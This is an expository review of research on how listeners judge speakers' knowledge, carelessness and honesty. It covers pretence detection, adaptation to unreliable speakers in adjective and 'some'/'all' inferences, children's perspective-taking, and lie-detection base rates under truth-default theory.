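A speaker is exposed only if someone finds out what they knew, and people seem to be poor at judging this from behaviour. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, in *Pretending not to know reveals a capacity for model-based self-simulation*, asked 1,001 adults to play Battleship or Hangman, in which players look for hidden ships or guess a hidden word. Each person played five normal games and five in which they could see the solution throughout but had to play as if they couldn't. They earned a bonus for playing convincingly.

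In Battleship, players pretending not to know the answer needed about as many guesses as in normal games. Their wrong guesses made sense for someone who didn't know the answer, and they slowed down where genuine players did. When participants then watched replays of other people's games and judged who was pretending, they were right 51 percent of the time in both games, no better than chance.

However, a simple computer classifier correctly identified pretence in 72 percent of cases in Battleship and 60 percent in Hangman, using only the players' typical decision time, the quality of their guesses and the number of irrational guesses. Pretenders tended to overact. Their games varied less in length than real ones, and in Battleship they exaggerated the natural changes in speed.

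Pretenders also had trouble imagining what they would have thought of without the answer. Shown the fruit "_A_A_A", 90 percent of genuine players guessed B or N, presumably thinking of "banana". Only 29 percent of pretenders who knew the word was "papaya" did the same. Many avoided the P, as if they realised that "papaya" would be hard to guess, but they didn't see that "banana" would have come to mind first.

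People feel less guilty about pretending in a game that rewards it than about deceiving a neighbour, and a conversation offers other clues, such as tone of voice, and a chance to ask questions. Still, participants failed to spot the pretence even though they had just pretended themselves and knew that about half of the players were doing so. Maria would probably learn more by asking the other neighbours whether they saw Paul go upstairs than by listening to how he sounds when he says he doesn't know about the upstairs windows.

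## Speakers known for saying too little or too much

If Paul once told Maria that some of her flowerpots had blown over, and she came home to find that they all had, she has reason to be careful about inferring "not all" the next time he says "some". Researchers have mostly studied this kind of learning about a speaker with size adjectives, because listeners' eye movements show what they infer from an adjective before they hear the noun.

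A listener who hears "Pick up the tall cup" usually expects there to be a shorter cup as well, as in Barr's experiments. This contrastive inference relies on Grice's second maxim of quantity, against saying too much, while the inference from "some" to "not all" relies on the first, against saying too little. Both should weaken if the speaker doesn't choose words carefully.

### A speaker who says "tall" for no reason

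In *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, Grodner and Sedivy (2011) tested this with 31 people who followed recorded instructions about four real objects. For "Pick up the tall cup", the objects included a tall cup and an even taller pitcher. Half of the displays also had a short cup, and the other half had an unrelated object instead. "The tall" fits both the tall cup and the pitcher, so a listener who looks mainly at the cup before hearing the noun must be using the short cup as a clue.

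Fifteen participants heard an ordinary speaker. The researchers told the other 16 that their speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. This speaker also misnamed objects five times, for instance calling a toothbrush a hairbrush, and three times told participants to put something in a place that didn't exist. He added a description in 197 of the 234 cases where a plain noun would have been enough.

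The short cup helped participants find the tall one early when the speaker was ordinary (p < .001), but it made no detectable difference when the speaker was impaired. Participants who heard the impaired speaker still looked at the two tall objects about as quickly as the other group did, so they were using the literal meaning of "tall" but not inferring a contrast from it.

The direct comparison between the speakers provides weaker evidence. For size adjectives, the difference was significant when the researchers averaged over participants (p < .05) but not when they averaged over sets of objects (p = .17). Descriptions of material, such as "the glass mug", gave some further support, since the difference in looks to the wrong glass object was significant in both analyses.

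The experiment also can't show what changed the participants' minds, because the impaired speaker differed from the ordinary one in three ways. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had been unusual, participants often mentioned the wrong names and impossible places, but rarely if ever the needless adjectives.

### Did the description or the behaviour matter?

In a follow-up, Grodner and Sedivy removed the description and the obvious mistakes, leaving only the needless adjectives. The speakers who overused adjectives no longer differed detectably from the ordinary speaker. But each group had fewer than 20 people, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

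Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019), in *Information Integration in Modulation of Pragmatic Inferences During Online Language Comprehension*, ran larger experiments on a computer. In the first two, 108 students heard 12 training instructions before the test. For half of them, the speaker used size adjectives needlessly, and in the second experiment sometimes wrongly. This had no detectable effect on how they interpreted adjectives in the test. The training used coloured shapes and the test used pictures of animals and objects, so participants may not have applied what they learned to the test.

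The next experiment combined training and test in a single run of 300 instructions. For one group, 93 percent of the instructions contained either a needless adjective or too little information to identify the object. This group drew a weaker contrastive inference than the group with an ordinary speaker. A final experiment added the description of the speaker's impairment and produced a similar reduction.

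Ryskin and colleagues conclude that even this treatment didn't fully eliminate the inference. Their estimates imply that about a quarter of the usual effect remained without the description, and none with it. But the difference between the two experiments was not significant, so the experiments don't show that the description added anything. In both experiments, the effect of the odd speaker was no weaker in the first half than in the second, which suggests that participants didn't need all 300 instructions to show it.

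Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, needed much less exposure. Their first experiment, with 48 students, reproduced the original result using both a description of the speaker and odd behaviour. The unreliable speaker gave 32 odd instructions, mixed with 16 normal ones that tested the inference. Of the odd instructions, 24 contained a needless description, 4 left out a necessary one and 4 used the wrong noun. The second experiment found the effect without the description of the speaker.

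| Experiment | Description given? | What the odd speaker did | Contrastive inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grodner and Sedivy, main experiment | Yes | Said too much, made mistakes | Not detectable |
| Grodner and Sedivy, follow-up | No | Said too much | No clear change |
| Ryskin and colleagues, short training | No | Said too much, sometimes made mistakes | No clear change |
| Ryskin and colleagues, 300 instructions | No | Said too much and too little | Weaker |
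| Ryskin and colleagues, 300 instructions | Yes | Said too much and too little | Weaker |
| Gardner and colleagues, second experiment | No | Said too much and too little, made mistakes | Not detectable |

A speaker's behaviour can therefore be enough to influence listeners, even without a description of the speaker. In both experiments that showed this, the speaker sometimes said too little. Speakers who only said too much had no clear effect unless listeners had also been told about an impairment. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differ in other ways, but there is separate evidence that listeners treat the two faults differently.

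### Why leaving things out counts for more

Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, introduced participants to two speakers. When there was a big cup and a small one, one speaker said which she meant and the other just said "Click on the cup". Participants then read new instructions and guessed who had said them. They attributed instructions that contained adjectives to the first speaker, even when neither speaker had used those adjectives before.

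Perhaps participants had learned only that the second speaker used short sentences. The next experiment tested this by having that speaker say "Click on the green cup" when both cups were green, which is longer but no more helpful. Although some participants went by sentence length, they mostly still expected the speaker to be uninformative elsewhere. This tendency became stronger when the instructions drew attention to the differences between the speakers.

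When one speaker used needless adjectives instead, participants noticed the longer sentences. But they didn't expect the speaker to be a poor judge of what listeners need, even when the researchers emphasised that the extra words were unhelpful.

Pogue and colleagues explain this difference by how common the two faults are. In simple tasks like these, ordinary speakers often say more than they need to but seldom leave out something essential. For example, if ordinary speakers add a needless adjective 30 percent of the time and careless speakers 60 percent, one needless adjective only doubles the odds that a speaker is careless. If ordinary speakers leave out a necessary adjective 2 percent of the time and careless speakers 20 percent, one omission multiplies those odds by ten. Needless adjectives also may not seem odd. People who rated the naturalness of the instructions from Ryskin's first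 experiment on a scale from 1 to 5 gave the needlessly detailed ones 4.83 and the others 4.88.

An omission is good evidence of carelessness only if the listener needed the missing information. Pogue and colleagues describe a study in which pairs of people rearranged blocks on puzzle boards. More than half of their descriptions were ambiguous if taken literally, but listeners understood them easily. For example, a speaker could say "put it above the red block" when there were two red blocks, because only one had space above it.

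### How a record weakens "not all"

These results fit a Bayesian account, in which a listener uses what a speaker says to learn about both the speaker and the facts. Suppose, for instance, that Laura now opens all three letters every day before she phones. In the earlier example, she said "some" a quarter of the time when all three had checks, and a listener who heard "some" put the chance of three checks at 1/9.

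Now suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Laura habitually says "some" whenever it is true, even when she could say "all". After some of her calls, he looks at the letters himself and finds that all three had checks.

| Times he has caught her saying "some" for "all" | Chance that she has the habit | Chance of three checks after her next "some" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 31% | 19% |
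| 2 | 64% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |

A speaker with the habit is four times as likely as an ordinary speaker to say "some" about three checks, so each discovery multiplies the odds of the habit by four. The last column rises towards the literal listener's 33 percent, as it did for Paul when he wanted to hide the damage. But if the listener ever heard Laura say "all", he would know she didn't have the habit.

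If he never looks at the letters, he learns much more slowly. Each "some" he hears then multiplies the odds that the speaker has the habit by only 4/3, because an ordinary speaker would also say "some" about one or two checks. He would learn about as much from ten unchecked reports of "some" as from two discoveries. Participants in the adjective experiments could see the objects, so they could tell at once when the speaker had said too much or too little.

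Listeners can also learn where a speaker draws the line between two words. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, by Mayn, Loy and Demberg, describes a 2020 study by Schuster and Degen in which participants noticed how two speakers differed in their use of expressions such as "might" and "probably", and interpreted each speaker accordingly. Schuster and Degen's model averages over possible speakers with different thresholds, such as how likely something must be before a speaker calls it probable. A listener could learn in the same way how many letters Laura means by "many".

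### Foreign accents

A listener who has never met a speaker may still have expectations based on the speaker's age or background. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, distinguish these group expectations from familiarity with an individual. They propose that listeners start with group expectations and refine them as they hear more.

One such expectation is that people still learning a language may not manage to say exactly what they mean. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews two studies of this. In 2018, Fairchild and Papafragou gave native English speakers a short biography of someone, followed by sentences that person had supposedly written. One was "Some people have noses with two nostrils", which is odd because all typical noses have two. Participants thought such sentences made more sense when the writer was a non-native speaker.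 In a further experiment, both writers had moved from China, but participants were more lenient only towards the one with a strong accent. So they seem to have been judging the writer's command of English rather than her nationality.

In the second study, by Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou (2020), someone looked in a refrigerator and said, "There are bananas and apples", without mentioning the pears. In written explanations, participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for non-native speakers as for native speakers.

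Neither result directly shows that listeners infer "not all" less often from a non-native speaker. A reader may notice that "some people" suggests "not all people" and forgive the writer for it. But a listener who thinks someone left out the pears because she didn't know the word has no reason to conclude there were no pears.

### Messages from a four-year-old

Mayn, Loy and Demberg compared beliefs about adults and children in a game where people send pictures instead of words. Suppose a participant sees a red square, a red triangle and a third object that isn't red, and receives the message "red". The sender could also have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square". A sender who meant the triangle should have sent "triangle", so the participant can infer that the sender meant the red square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was to be the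 one the sender meant.

Some participants believed the messages came from an adult, and others believed they came from a four-year-old at a local kindergarten. The 79 participants in the first experiment gave the square an average of 70.8 points if they thought the sender was an adult and 57.3 if they thought it was a child. However, the children had supposedly been writing to an alien, which may have affected how participants interpreted their messages. The second experiment, with 160 people, replaced the alien with photographs of a child. The averages were 70.7 for the adult sender and 62.2 for the child, a smaller but still clear difference.

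Between these experiments, the researchers tried a version with neither the alien nor the photographs and found no clear effect. They suggest that participants need help imagining a young child. If so, people may often fail to use what they know about a speaker unless something reminds them of it.

When asked to explain their answers, only nine participants in each experiment mentioned doubts about the sender's reasoning. Those who doubted an adult mostly thought the adult might have rushed or not paid attention, while those who doubted a child wondered whether a four-year-old could reason that way.

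Mayn and colleagues model these doubts with a weight, λ, which is the listener's confidence that the sender always picks the best message. The alternative is a sender who picks any true message at random. Either kind must send "red" for the square. For the triangle, the careful sender always sends "triangle", while the random one sends "red" half of the time. If the two objects are equally likely beforehand, then:

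P(square | "red") = 1 / [1 + (1 − λ)/2] = 2 / (3 − λ)

The probability that the sender means the square is 1 if the listener is sure that the sender is careful, and 2/3 if he is sure that the sender picks a description at random. It can't be lower than 2/3, because a random sender has two ways to describe the triangle and only one way to describe the square. But both averages for the child were below 2/3, and many participants split their points equally between the two red objects.

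### When the speaker picks words at random

To find out why, Mayn, Duff and colleagues, in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, replaced the child with a computer program and told participants that it chose at random among the true messages. The correct answer was therefore about 67 points for the square, but most of the 79 participants whose answers they analysed gave it about 50. In each half of the experiment, at most five people consistently answered close to 67.

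Some participants had practised listing every message true of each object. They did this correctly 95 percent of the time, but the practice didn't improve their estimates. A reviewer suggested that an estimate of 50 could be right if participants thought the program was more likely to choose objects with more available messages. The researchers consider this unlikely, and the assumption does seem too elaborate for so many people to have made.

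The same mistake would matter for "some". If Laura picked at random between "some" and "all" whenever both were true, the chance of three checks after "some" would be 1/5, compared with 1/9 for an ordinary speaker and 1/3 for a literal listener. A listener should therefore keep part of the inference even if he thinks Laura gives no thought to her words. The results with the program suggest that many people would drop it completely.

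People may do better when they learn from experience. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 participants play with two partners, one who chose messages carefully and one who picked true messages at random. After each round, participants saw which object their partner had meant. They became more confident with the careful partner and less confident with the random one, but with both they usually chose the object a careful speaker would have meant. The researchers call this a limited adjustment because only confidence changed. But choosing that object was also the best strategy, since it was correct two times out of three even with the random partner.

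### Different words, carelessness or deceit

Suppose Laura has said three times that some of the letters had checks when all of them did. Her listener may conclude that she uses "some" to mean "at least some", that she is careless, or that she wants to hide how much money has arrived. Each explanation gives him a reason to doubt that "some" implies "not all" the next time she says it, but they have different implications for how he should interpret everything else she says.

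If she just uses "some" differently, he can keep trusting her other words. For example, he can still infer from "most of the letters have checks" that not all do. If she is careless, he should be wary of her "most" too, and perhaps check her figures. If she is hiding money, he should expect her to say too little only when it helps her. He can therefore rely on her "some" when saying "all" would have helped her, as Maria could with the glazier.

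The eye movements alone can't distinguish these explanations. Ryskin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may simply have learned a new meaning for "big" and "small". Pogue's results count against this as a general explanation, because her participants extended what they had learned to adjectives they hadn't heard the speaker use. Ryskin and colleagues also point out that a listener may still believe the speaker is cooperative but suspect that she sees a different set of objects. Someone who says "the big dog" when you can see only one dog may be able to see another.

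Wu and Cai's model of conversation partners separates some of these possibilities. One parameter covers what a partner is likely to say and how they are likely to word it, another covers how reliably their words match what they mean, and a third covers how much they know. Listeners who suspect deceit also have to consider what the speaker wants them to believe, as in Barnett's model of persuasive speakers.

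Whether listeners blame a speaker for an omission depends partly on why they think it happened. Mayn, Loy and Demberg describe a 2021 study by Ip and Papafragou in which participants considered native speakers untrustworthy for saying too little, presumably because they seemed to do it on purpose. Participants were less distrustful of non-native speakers with limited English who said the same sentences. An innocent explanation can protect a speaker from distrust, but if it also stops the listener from inferring "not all", it is of little use to someone who wants to mislead with "some". Laura can mislead her listener this way only if the listener thinks she chooses her words carefully.

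## How children learn to allow for ignorant and unhelpful speakers

On the standard account, listeners draw an implicature by reasoning about the speaker, so a child who can infer "not all" from "some" should also be able to withhold that inference when the speaker doesn't know the facts. But if assessing the speaker is a separate skill, children might draw implicatures for years before they learn when not to. In *The Role of Perspective-Taking in Children's Quantity Implicatures*, Wilson, Lawrence and Katsos (2022) set out both possibilities and found more support for a separate skill. Other researchers, however, have found that even four-year-olds can take a speaker's knowledge into account.

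The age at which children draw implicatures at all depends heavily on the test. Papafragou's *The development of scalar implicatures* (2023) cites a 2001 study in which even ten-year-olds had trouble with "Some giraffes have long necks". In simpler tasks, children succeed between about three and a half and five. For example, when Stiller, Goodman and Frank asked three-year-olds to find a friend with glasses, the children chose a face with only glasses over one with glasses and a top hat.

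Young children may struggle with the harder tests because they don't think of the stronger sentence. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes a study in which children saw a picture of a cat, a cow and a dog, all asleep. Four-year-olds accepted "the cat and the cow are sleeping", but children rejected the sentence when it began with "only".

### Matching a sentence to a speaker

Hochstein, Bale, Fox and Barner (2016) tested whether children connect a vague statement with a speaker who lacks information. Hochstein, Bale and Barner (2017) describe a version of the task in *Scalar implicature in absence of epistemic reasoning*. A toy figure called Captain Blue wears a blindfold, while another, Farmer Brown, can see. A toy bear announces that there is a cup and a plate, and takes the plate. Then someone says, "The bear took a cup or a plate." Farmer Brown would have named the plate,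 so the speaker is probably Captain Blue. In the 2016 study, five-year-olds succeeded at this kind of task, but four-year-olds failed.

Papafragou, Friedberg and Cohen (2018), in *The Role of Speaker Knowledge in Children's Pragmatic Inferences*, found the same difference with "some" and "all". They showed 32 four-year-olds and 32 five-year-olds videos of a girl colouring a star. One observer saw her colour all of it, and another saw only part of this. The five-year-olds reliably matched "The girl colored some of the star" to the partly informed observer and the sentence with "all" to the other, but the four-year-olds did not. The four-year-olds improved when it was easier to tell what the observers knew. Removing the sentences did not help them when they still had to keep track of what each observer knew. Their main difficulty may therefore have been working out who knew what, not interpreting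 "some".

*Gricean epistemic reasoning in 4-year-olds* (Kampa and Papafragou, 2017) made the speaker's knowledge easier to see. Children looked at two pictures of a girl behind a box with two compartments, one containing a spoon and the other a bowl. The children could see both objects in each picture. The girl could see both in one picture, but in the other the bowl's compartment was closed on her side. The children heard her say either "I see a spoon and a bowl" or "I see a spoon", and had to point to the box she was talking about.

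The girl can't mention a bowl that she can't see, so for the longer sentence the child needs to know only what is visible to her. The shorter sentence is true of both boxes, so to choose the one with the closed compartment, the child also has to realise that the girl would have mentioned the bowl if she had seen it. Of 26 four-year-olds, 25 chose correctly at least three times out of four after the longer sentence, and 19 did so after the shorter one. All the adults passed both tests.

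Papafragou reports similar results from the full study, published in 2020. Four-year-olds chose correctly 96 percent of the time after the longer sentence and 69 percent after the shorter one, where guessing would give 50 percent (p = .021). Five-year-olds performed like adults. This is reasonable evidence that many four-year-olds can take into account what a speaker knows, though in the 2017 version the researchers excluded six children who twice said that the girl knew about the hidden object.

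The ability did not carry over easily to pictures. In a follow-up with 25 children of each age, the girl drew what she saw instead of describing it. Neither age group reliably matched a drawing of one object to the box with the closed compartment. With simpler drawings the five-year-olds succeeded, but the four-year-olds still failed. Papafragou suggests that children find it hard to treat a detailed picture as a symbol.

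### A card that the puppet can't see

Wilson and colleagues used a card game much like the one in which adults sometimes chose a card that the speaker couldn't see. A child and a puppet sat on opposite sides of a display of four cards, and a screen hid one card from the puppet. In the critical condition, the hidden card showed only pears and a visible one showed pears and bananas. The puppet again asked for "the card with pears", so he must have meant the visible one.

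The children were five or six years old in the first experiment and five to seven in the second. The table shows how many participants chose correctly at least five times out of six.

| Cards that match "pears" | Children, first experiment (33) | Adults (36) | Children, second experiment (25) | Adults (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visible card | 33 | 36 | 25 | 18 |
| Two visible cards, only one of them with nothing but pears | 33 | 35 | 23 | 18 |
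| Two identical cards, one hidden from the puppet | 14 | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| Visible card with pears and bananas, hidden card with pears only | 4 | 27 | 8 | 14 |

Almost every child drew the implicature when the puppet could see both cards, but most also drew it when he couldn't have intended it. They could say which card he couldn't see, so they hadn't forgotten about the screen. They had also passed a standard test of understanding that other people can have false beliefs.

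Two features of the first experiment may have made it too hard. In the warm-up game, children had described the hidden card to the puppet, and some may have thought they should keep showing it to him. The hidden card in the critical condition also had five pears, while the visible one had only three. Wilson and colleagues corrected both problems in the second experiment. Children then did nearly as well as adults with the identical cards, but still much worse in the critical condition (p = .005).

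Another possibility is that "the card with pears" seemed a poor description of a card that also had bananas. To check this, the researchers showed 49 other adults the cards from the puppet's side and asked them to rate the instruction. They rated it "good" or "kind of good" 95 percent of the time, but they chose "good" only 43 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when the instruction mentioned both fruits. The wording may have caused some of the errors, though it probably can't explain why children made so many more than adults.

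### Why four-year-olds can pass one test and six-year-olds fail another

In the spoon task, a child who considers only her own view can't choose between the boxes, because she sees the same two objects in each. The pictures differ only in what the girl can see, and the words "I see" draw further attention to the girl's view. In the card game, one card fits the request perfectly from the child's own view, so to choose correctly she has to ignore it and act on what the puppet sees.

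The results with identical cards support this explanation. The child's own view also leaves her with a tie there, and in the second experiment 20 of the 25 children passed, compared with 8 in the critical condition. Guessing can't account for this, since a child who guessed every time would have only an 11 percent chance of getting five or more out of six right. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the tie makes children notice that the puppet sees something different.

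They also doubt that the spoon task requires an implicature. A child might reject the fully open box because "I see a spoon" describes it badly, or might treat the task as a choice between two speakers. Either way, the child has to combine what the girl can see with an expectation about how much the girl would say. Four-year-olds therefore seem able to connect what a speaker can see with how informative she is, though the objection leaves open whether they use this knowledge to interpret a sentence.

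Hochstein and colleagues gave both kinds of task to the same people, 18 autistic adolescents aged 12 to 18 and 17 non-autistic adults. In one task, participants had to decide whether the blindfolded figure had made a statement with "or". The adolescents were right 83 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the adults. In another task, Farmer Brown looked in either two or all of three boxes. Participants first had to say correctly whether he knew what was in the third box. They then heard him say that "some" or "two" of the boxes contained, for example, strawberries, and were asked whether the third box contained any.

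If Farmer Brown had looked in all three boxes, the adolescents and adults were about equally likely to infer that the third had no strawberries (78 and 75 percent). If he had looked in only two, the correct answer was "I don't know", which adults gave 83 percent of the time and adolescents 48 percent. Most of the adolescents' errors were "no", as if he had looked in all three. They knew that he hadn't looked in the third box but often didn't use this when interpreting his words. The study had no non-autistic adolescents, so it can't show whether the difference was due to autism or age.

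### Teachers who leave things out

Children can also go wrong by assuming that a speaker is helpful. When a teacher demonstrates one function of a new toy, even toddlers tend to explore the rest of it less, apparently because they assume she would have shown them anything else it could do. This inference resembles an ad hoc implicature without words, and a teacher can therefore mislead a child with an accurate demonstration.

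By the age of six or seven, children object when a teacher leaves out relevant information. In a 2014 study by Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz, children watched a puppet teach another puppet one function of a toy. They rated the teacher lower if they knew that the toy had three more functions than if it had only the one he taught. When he later demonstrated one function of a new toy, they explored it more widely if he had left out functions before. They made allowances for him, much as a listener might after finding that a speaker had said "some" when she meant "all".

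Gweon and Asaba tested younger children too. Each child rated both a teacher who had shown everything a toy could do and a teacher who had left out three of its four functions. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Age | Teacher they rated first | Showed everything | Left out three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Showed everything | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7 | Left things out | 15.9 | 8.6 |
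| 5 | Showed everything | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | Left things out | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 4 | Showed everything | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 | Left things out | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The four- and five-year-olds marked the less informative teacher down only if they had already rated the fully informative one. Another group gave low ratings to a teacher who used the wrong names for familiar objects, so the children weren't just generous to whoever came first. Starting with a teacher who named objects correctly did not lead them to mark the less informative teacher down. When 32 other four-year-olds watched both toy teachers before choosing the better one, 72 percent picked the teacher who had shown everything, and the order made little difference.

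Gweon and Asaba conclude that younger children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have done, and that a complete demonstration gives them a point of comparison. The same explanation might apply to children who accept "some" because they don't think of "all". However, the main analysis excluded 34 of 98 four- and five-year-olds because they failed a check on how they used the rating scale, although the pattern was the same when the researchers included them.

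Before the teacher appeared, these children had watched someone discover everything the toy could do, so they knew exactly what the teacher left out. People misled by true statements usually don't know what was omitted. The results therefore show when children disapprove of an omission they know about, but not when they begin to suspect one.

### Didn't know or didn't tell

A teacher who leaves something out may not know it or may be unwilling to share it. Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017) found in *Didn't know, or didn't show* that preschoolers can tell the difference. The 24 children in their analysis, aged four to six, watched teachers explore a toy and then demonstrate it to someone else. All the children first saw a teacher who discovered and demonstrated all four of the toy's functions.

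The children gave an average rating of 7.8 out of 20 to a teacher who had discovered four functions but showed only one. They gave 11.5 to a teacher who had discovered just one function and showed it (p = .017), although both teachers taught the learner the same thing. The children also gave a lower rating to a teacher who showed one of the four functions she knew than to one who showed two.

To help the children, Bass and colleagues gave them cards with pictures of what each teacher had discovered and what she had taught. A child could have rewarded teachers whose two pictures matched, without thinking about the teachers' motives. But the children at least judged a teacher by what she knew as well as by how much she taught.

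A 2012 model by Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors treats a speaker's knowledge and helpfulness as separate unknowns. The child starts with expectations about both and revises them as she learns how accurate the speaker is. Suppose someone tells her which of two cups has a sweet under it. If he knows, he is always right when he wants to help and always wrong when he wants to mislead her. If he doesn't know, he is right half the time either way. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he knows, and then finds that he was wrong.

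| How likely she thought he was to be helpful | Chance that he didn't know | Chance that he is unhelpful | Chance that his next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Two children who see a speaker make the same mistake, and reason about it in the same way, may still explain it differently if one is more trusting. The more trusting child mostly attributes the mistake to ignorance, while the other thinks it just as likely that the speaker misled her on purpose. Shafto and colleagues explain why three- and four-year-olds respond differently to unreliable speakers by proposing that children's default assumptions about how helpful people are change between these ages. A three-year-old who seems to ignore a speaker's intentions may therefore be considering them but starting from different expectations. On this account, children need not learn to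 consider knowledge at one age and intent at another.

It also covers omissions less directly than errors. A child can see that the sweet isn't under the cup, but she can learn from an incomplete demonstration only if she realises that the teacher could have shown more. Four- and five-year-olds often need help realising this.

### Part of the inference or an addition

Wilson and colleagues argue that the children in the card game drew implicatures without considering what the puppet knew. If the children had been checking his knowledge when he could see both cards, they should have found it no harder to notice when he couldn't see one of them. Every child who passed the critical condition also passed with identical cards, but many passed only with identical cards. This suggests that children first learn to use someone else's view to choose between answers that seem equally good, and later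 to override an answer that looks right to them. However, the researchers didn't follow any of the children as they grew up.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. Children might assume that a speaker knows everything relevant, use this assumption to draw the implicature, and then fail to revise the assumption when a screen goes up. Keeping an assumption is easier than changing it, so the two conditions may not be equally hard. Similarly, adults in the box experiment with the dot patterns inferred "not all" from a partly informed speaker more often when they had something else to remember.

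The failures could also come from a general difficulty in resisting the obvious answer. Porrini's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Trento, *Cooperative Intentions and Epistemic Reasoning in Scalar Implicature Derivation*, investigates the ability to resist it, called inhibitory control, alongside intention-reading and perspective-taking between the ages of 2 and 17. If children with better inhibitory control were also better at ignoring the hidden card, the failures would be weaker evidence of how children draw implicatures.

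Children can draw an implicature without checking whether the particular speaker is well informed, so the check seems to be an extra step that they learn later. But they may still rely on the competence assumption, a general expectation that speakers know what they are talking about. The order of development is therefore better evidence about checking this assumption than about the assumption itself. The grammatical theory can explain the same order if children first choose the parse with the silent "only" and later learn when a speaker's ignorance should rule it out.

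## How seldom people become suspicious in ordinary conversation

In most experiments on distrust, researchers give participants a reason to doubt the speaker. They say that Laura left a letter unopened, that the other card player is an opponent, or that the adviser earns a commission. In ordinary conversation, listeners have to think of such reasons themselves. Maria may be able to allow for Paul's interest in the window bill, but only if it occurs to her that he has one.

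Research on lie detection offers the best evidence of how often people doubt a speaker. But it concerns honesty rather than knowledge, so it doesn't show how often listeners would wonder, unprompted, whether Laura had opened every letter.

### Belief as the starting point

In his truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people presume others are honest, and that the possibility of deception usually doesn't come to mind unless something prompts it. This default differs from truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. A juror who considers whether a witness is lying and wrongly decides to believe her shows truth bias, but has left the default state.

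Levine lists several triggers that can end the default:

- an apparent motive to deceive
- behaviour that seems dishonest
- statements that don't fit together
- a conflict with something the listener knows
- a warning from someone else

If a trigger is strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious and looks for evidence. Listeners need more evidence to conclude that the speaker is lying than to become suspicious, and those who don't find enough will eventually go back to believing the speaker.

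Motives seem to matter most when they are obvious. In experiments that Levine, Kim and Blair published in 2010, people almost always believed confessions but more often doubted denials, since a guilty person has a reason to deny what he did. Knowing that Paul fitted the windows could make Maria doubt him in the same way, but only if she remembers it.

Listeners can also become suspicious long after a conversation. In a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues, people had discovered most lies through a confession or outside evidence, often well after the event, and seldom from the liar's behavior. Levine concludes that people who detect lies well ask useful questions instead of looking for nervous gestures. In one of his studies, experts who could freely question possible cheaters judged them with more than 90 percent accuracy.

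He also thinks the default serves people well, because most of what they hear is honest. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 Americans by Serota, Levine and Boster, the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero, and a few people told most of the lies. Frequent liars may have misreported how often they lie, but the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed diary studies.

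### What 54 percent accuracy means when lies are rare

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard source for figures on lie detection, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or special aids. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, so they believed more than half of the lies.

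Most of these experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. If q is the share of messages that are lies, and judges keep the same success rates, then:

Accuracy = 0.61 × (1 − q) + 0.47 × q

The table compares these judges with a listener who believes everything.

| Share of messages that are lies | Accuracy of the judges | Accuracy of a listener who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
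| 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |

A judge who recognised truths and lies equally well, at 54 percent each, would have an overall accuracy of 54 percent whatever the share of lies. Leaning towards belief therefore raises accuracy by about six points when a tenth of the messages are lies.

If someone hears 100 messages, ten of which are lies, then at the success rates Bond and DePaulo found, she will doubt about five of the lies and 35 of the truths. Only 12 percent of the messages she doubts will be lies, hardly more than the 10 percent she would get by choosing at random. Doubting messages at these rates is better than believing everything only if believing a lie does more than about seven times as much harm as doubting a truth. That may be so when she is buying a house, but not when she is talking with her neighbours.

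The calculation assumes that people don't adjust when lies become rarer. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* tested this in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, as the equation predicts. This held for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

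Levine's approach and interpersonal deception theory disagree about whether live conversation helps people detect lies. Interpersonal deception theory holds that listeners do sense deception and that interaction makes a difference. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to a 2015 article by Burgoon, counters that listeners have repeatedly proved insensitive to whether a speaker is honest. The three experiments support this claim, at least for the proportion of lies.

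### What listeners think about when nobody asks

Judges in lie-detection experiments know that some messages may be lies. To find out what happens without this prompt, David Clare and Levine had 72 people watch recorded interviews and write down their thoughts. People who had not yet answered a question about honesty mentioned honesty for 4.23 percent of messages, compared with 23.93 percent for those who had. In a second experiment, 68 people interviewed someone face to face, and the figures were below 1 percent and 8.46 percent.

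These figures also count thoughts that the speaker was telling the truth, so suspicion was even rarer. But the speakers were talking about themselves in a university study, and listeners had little reason to care whether they were honest.

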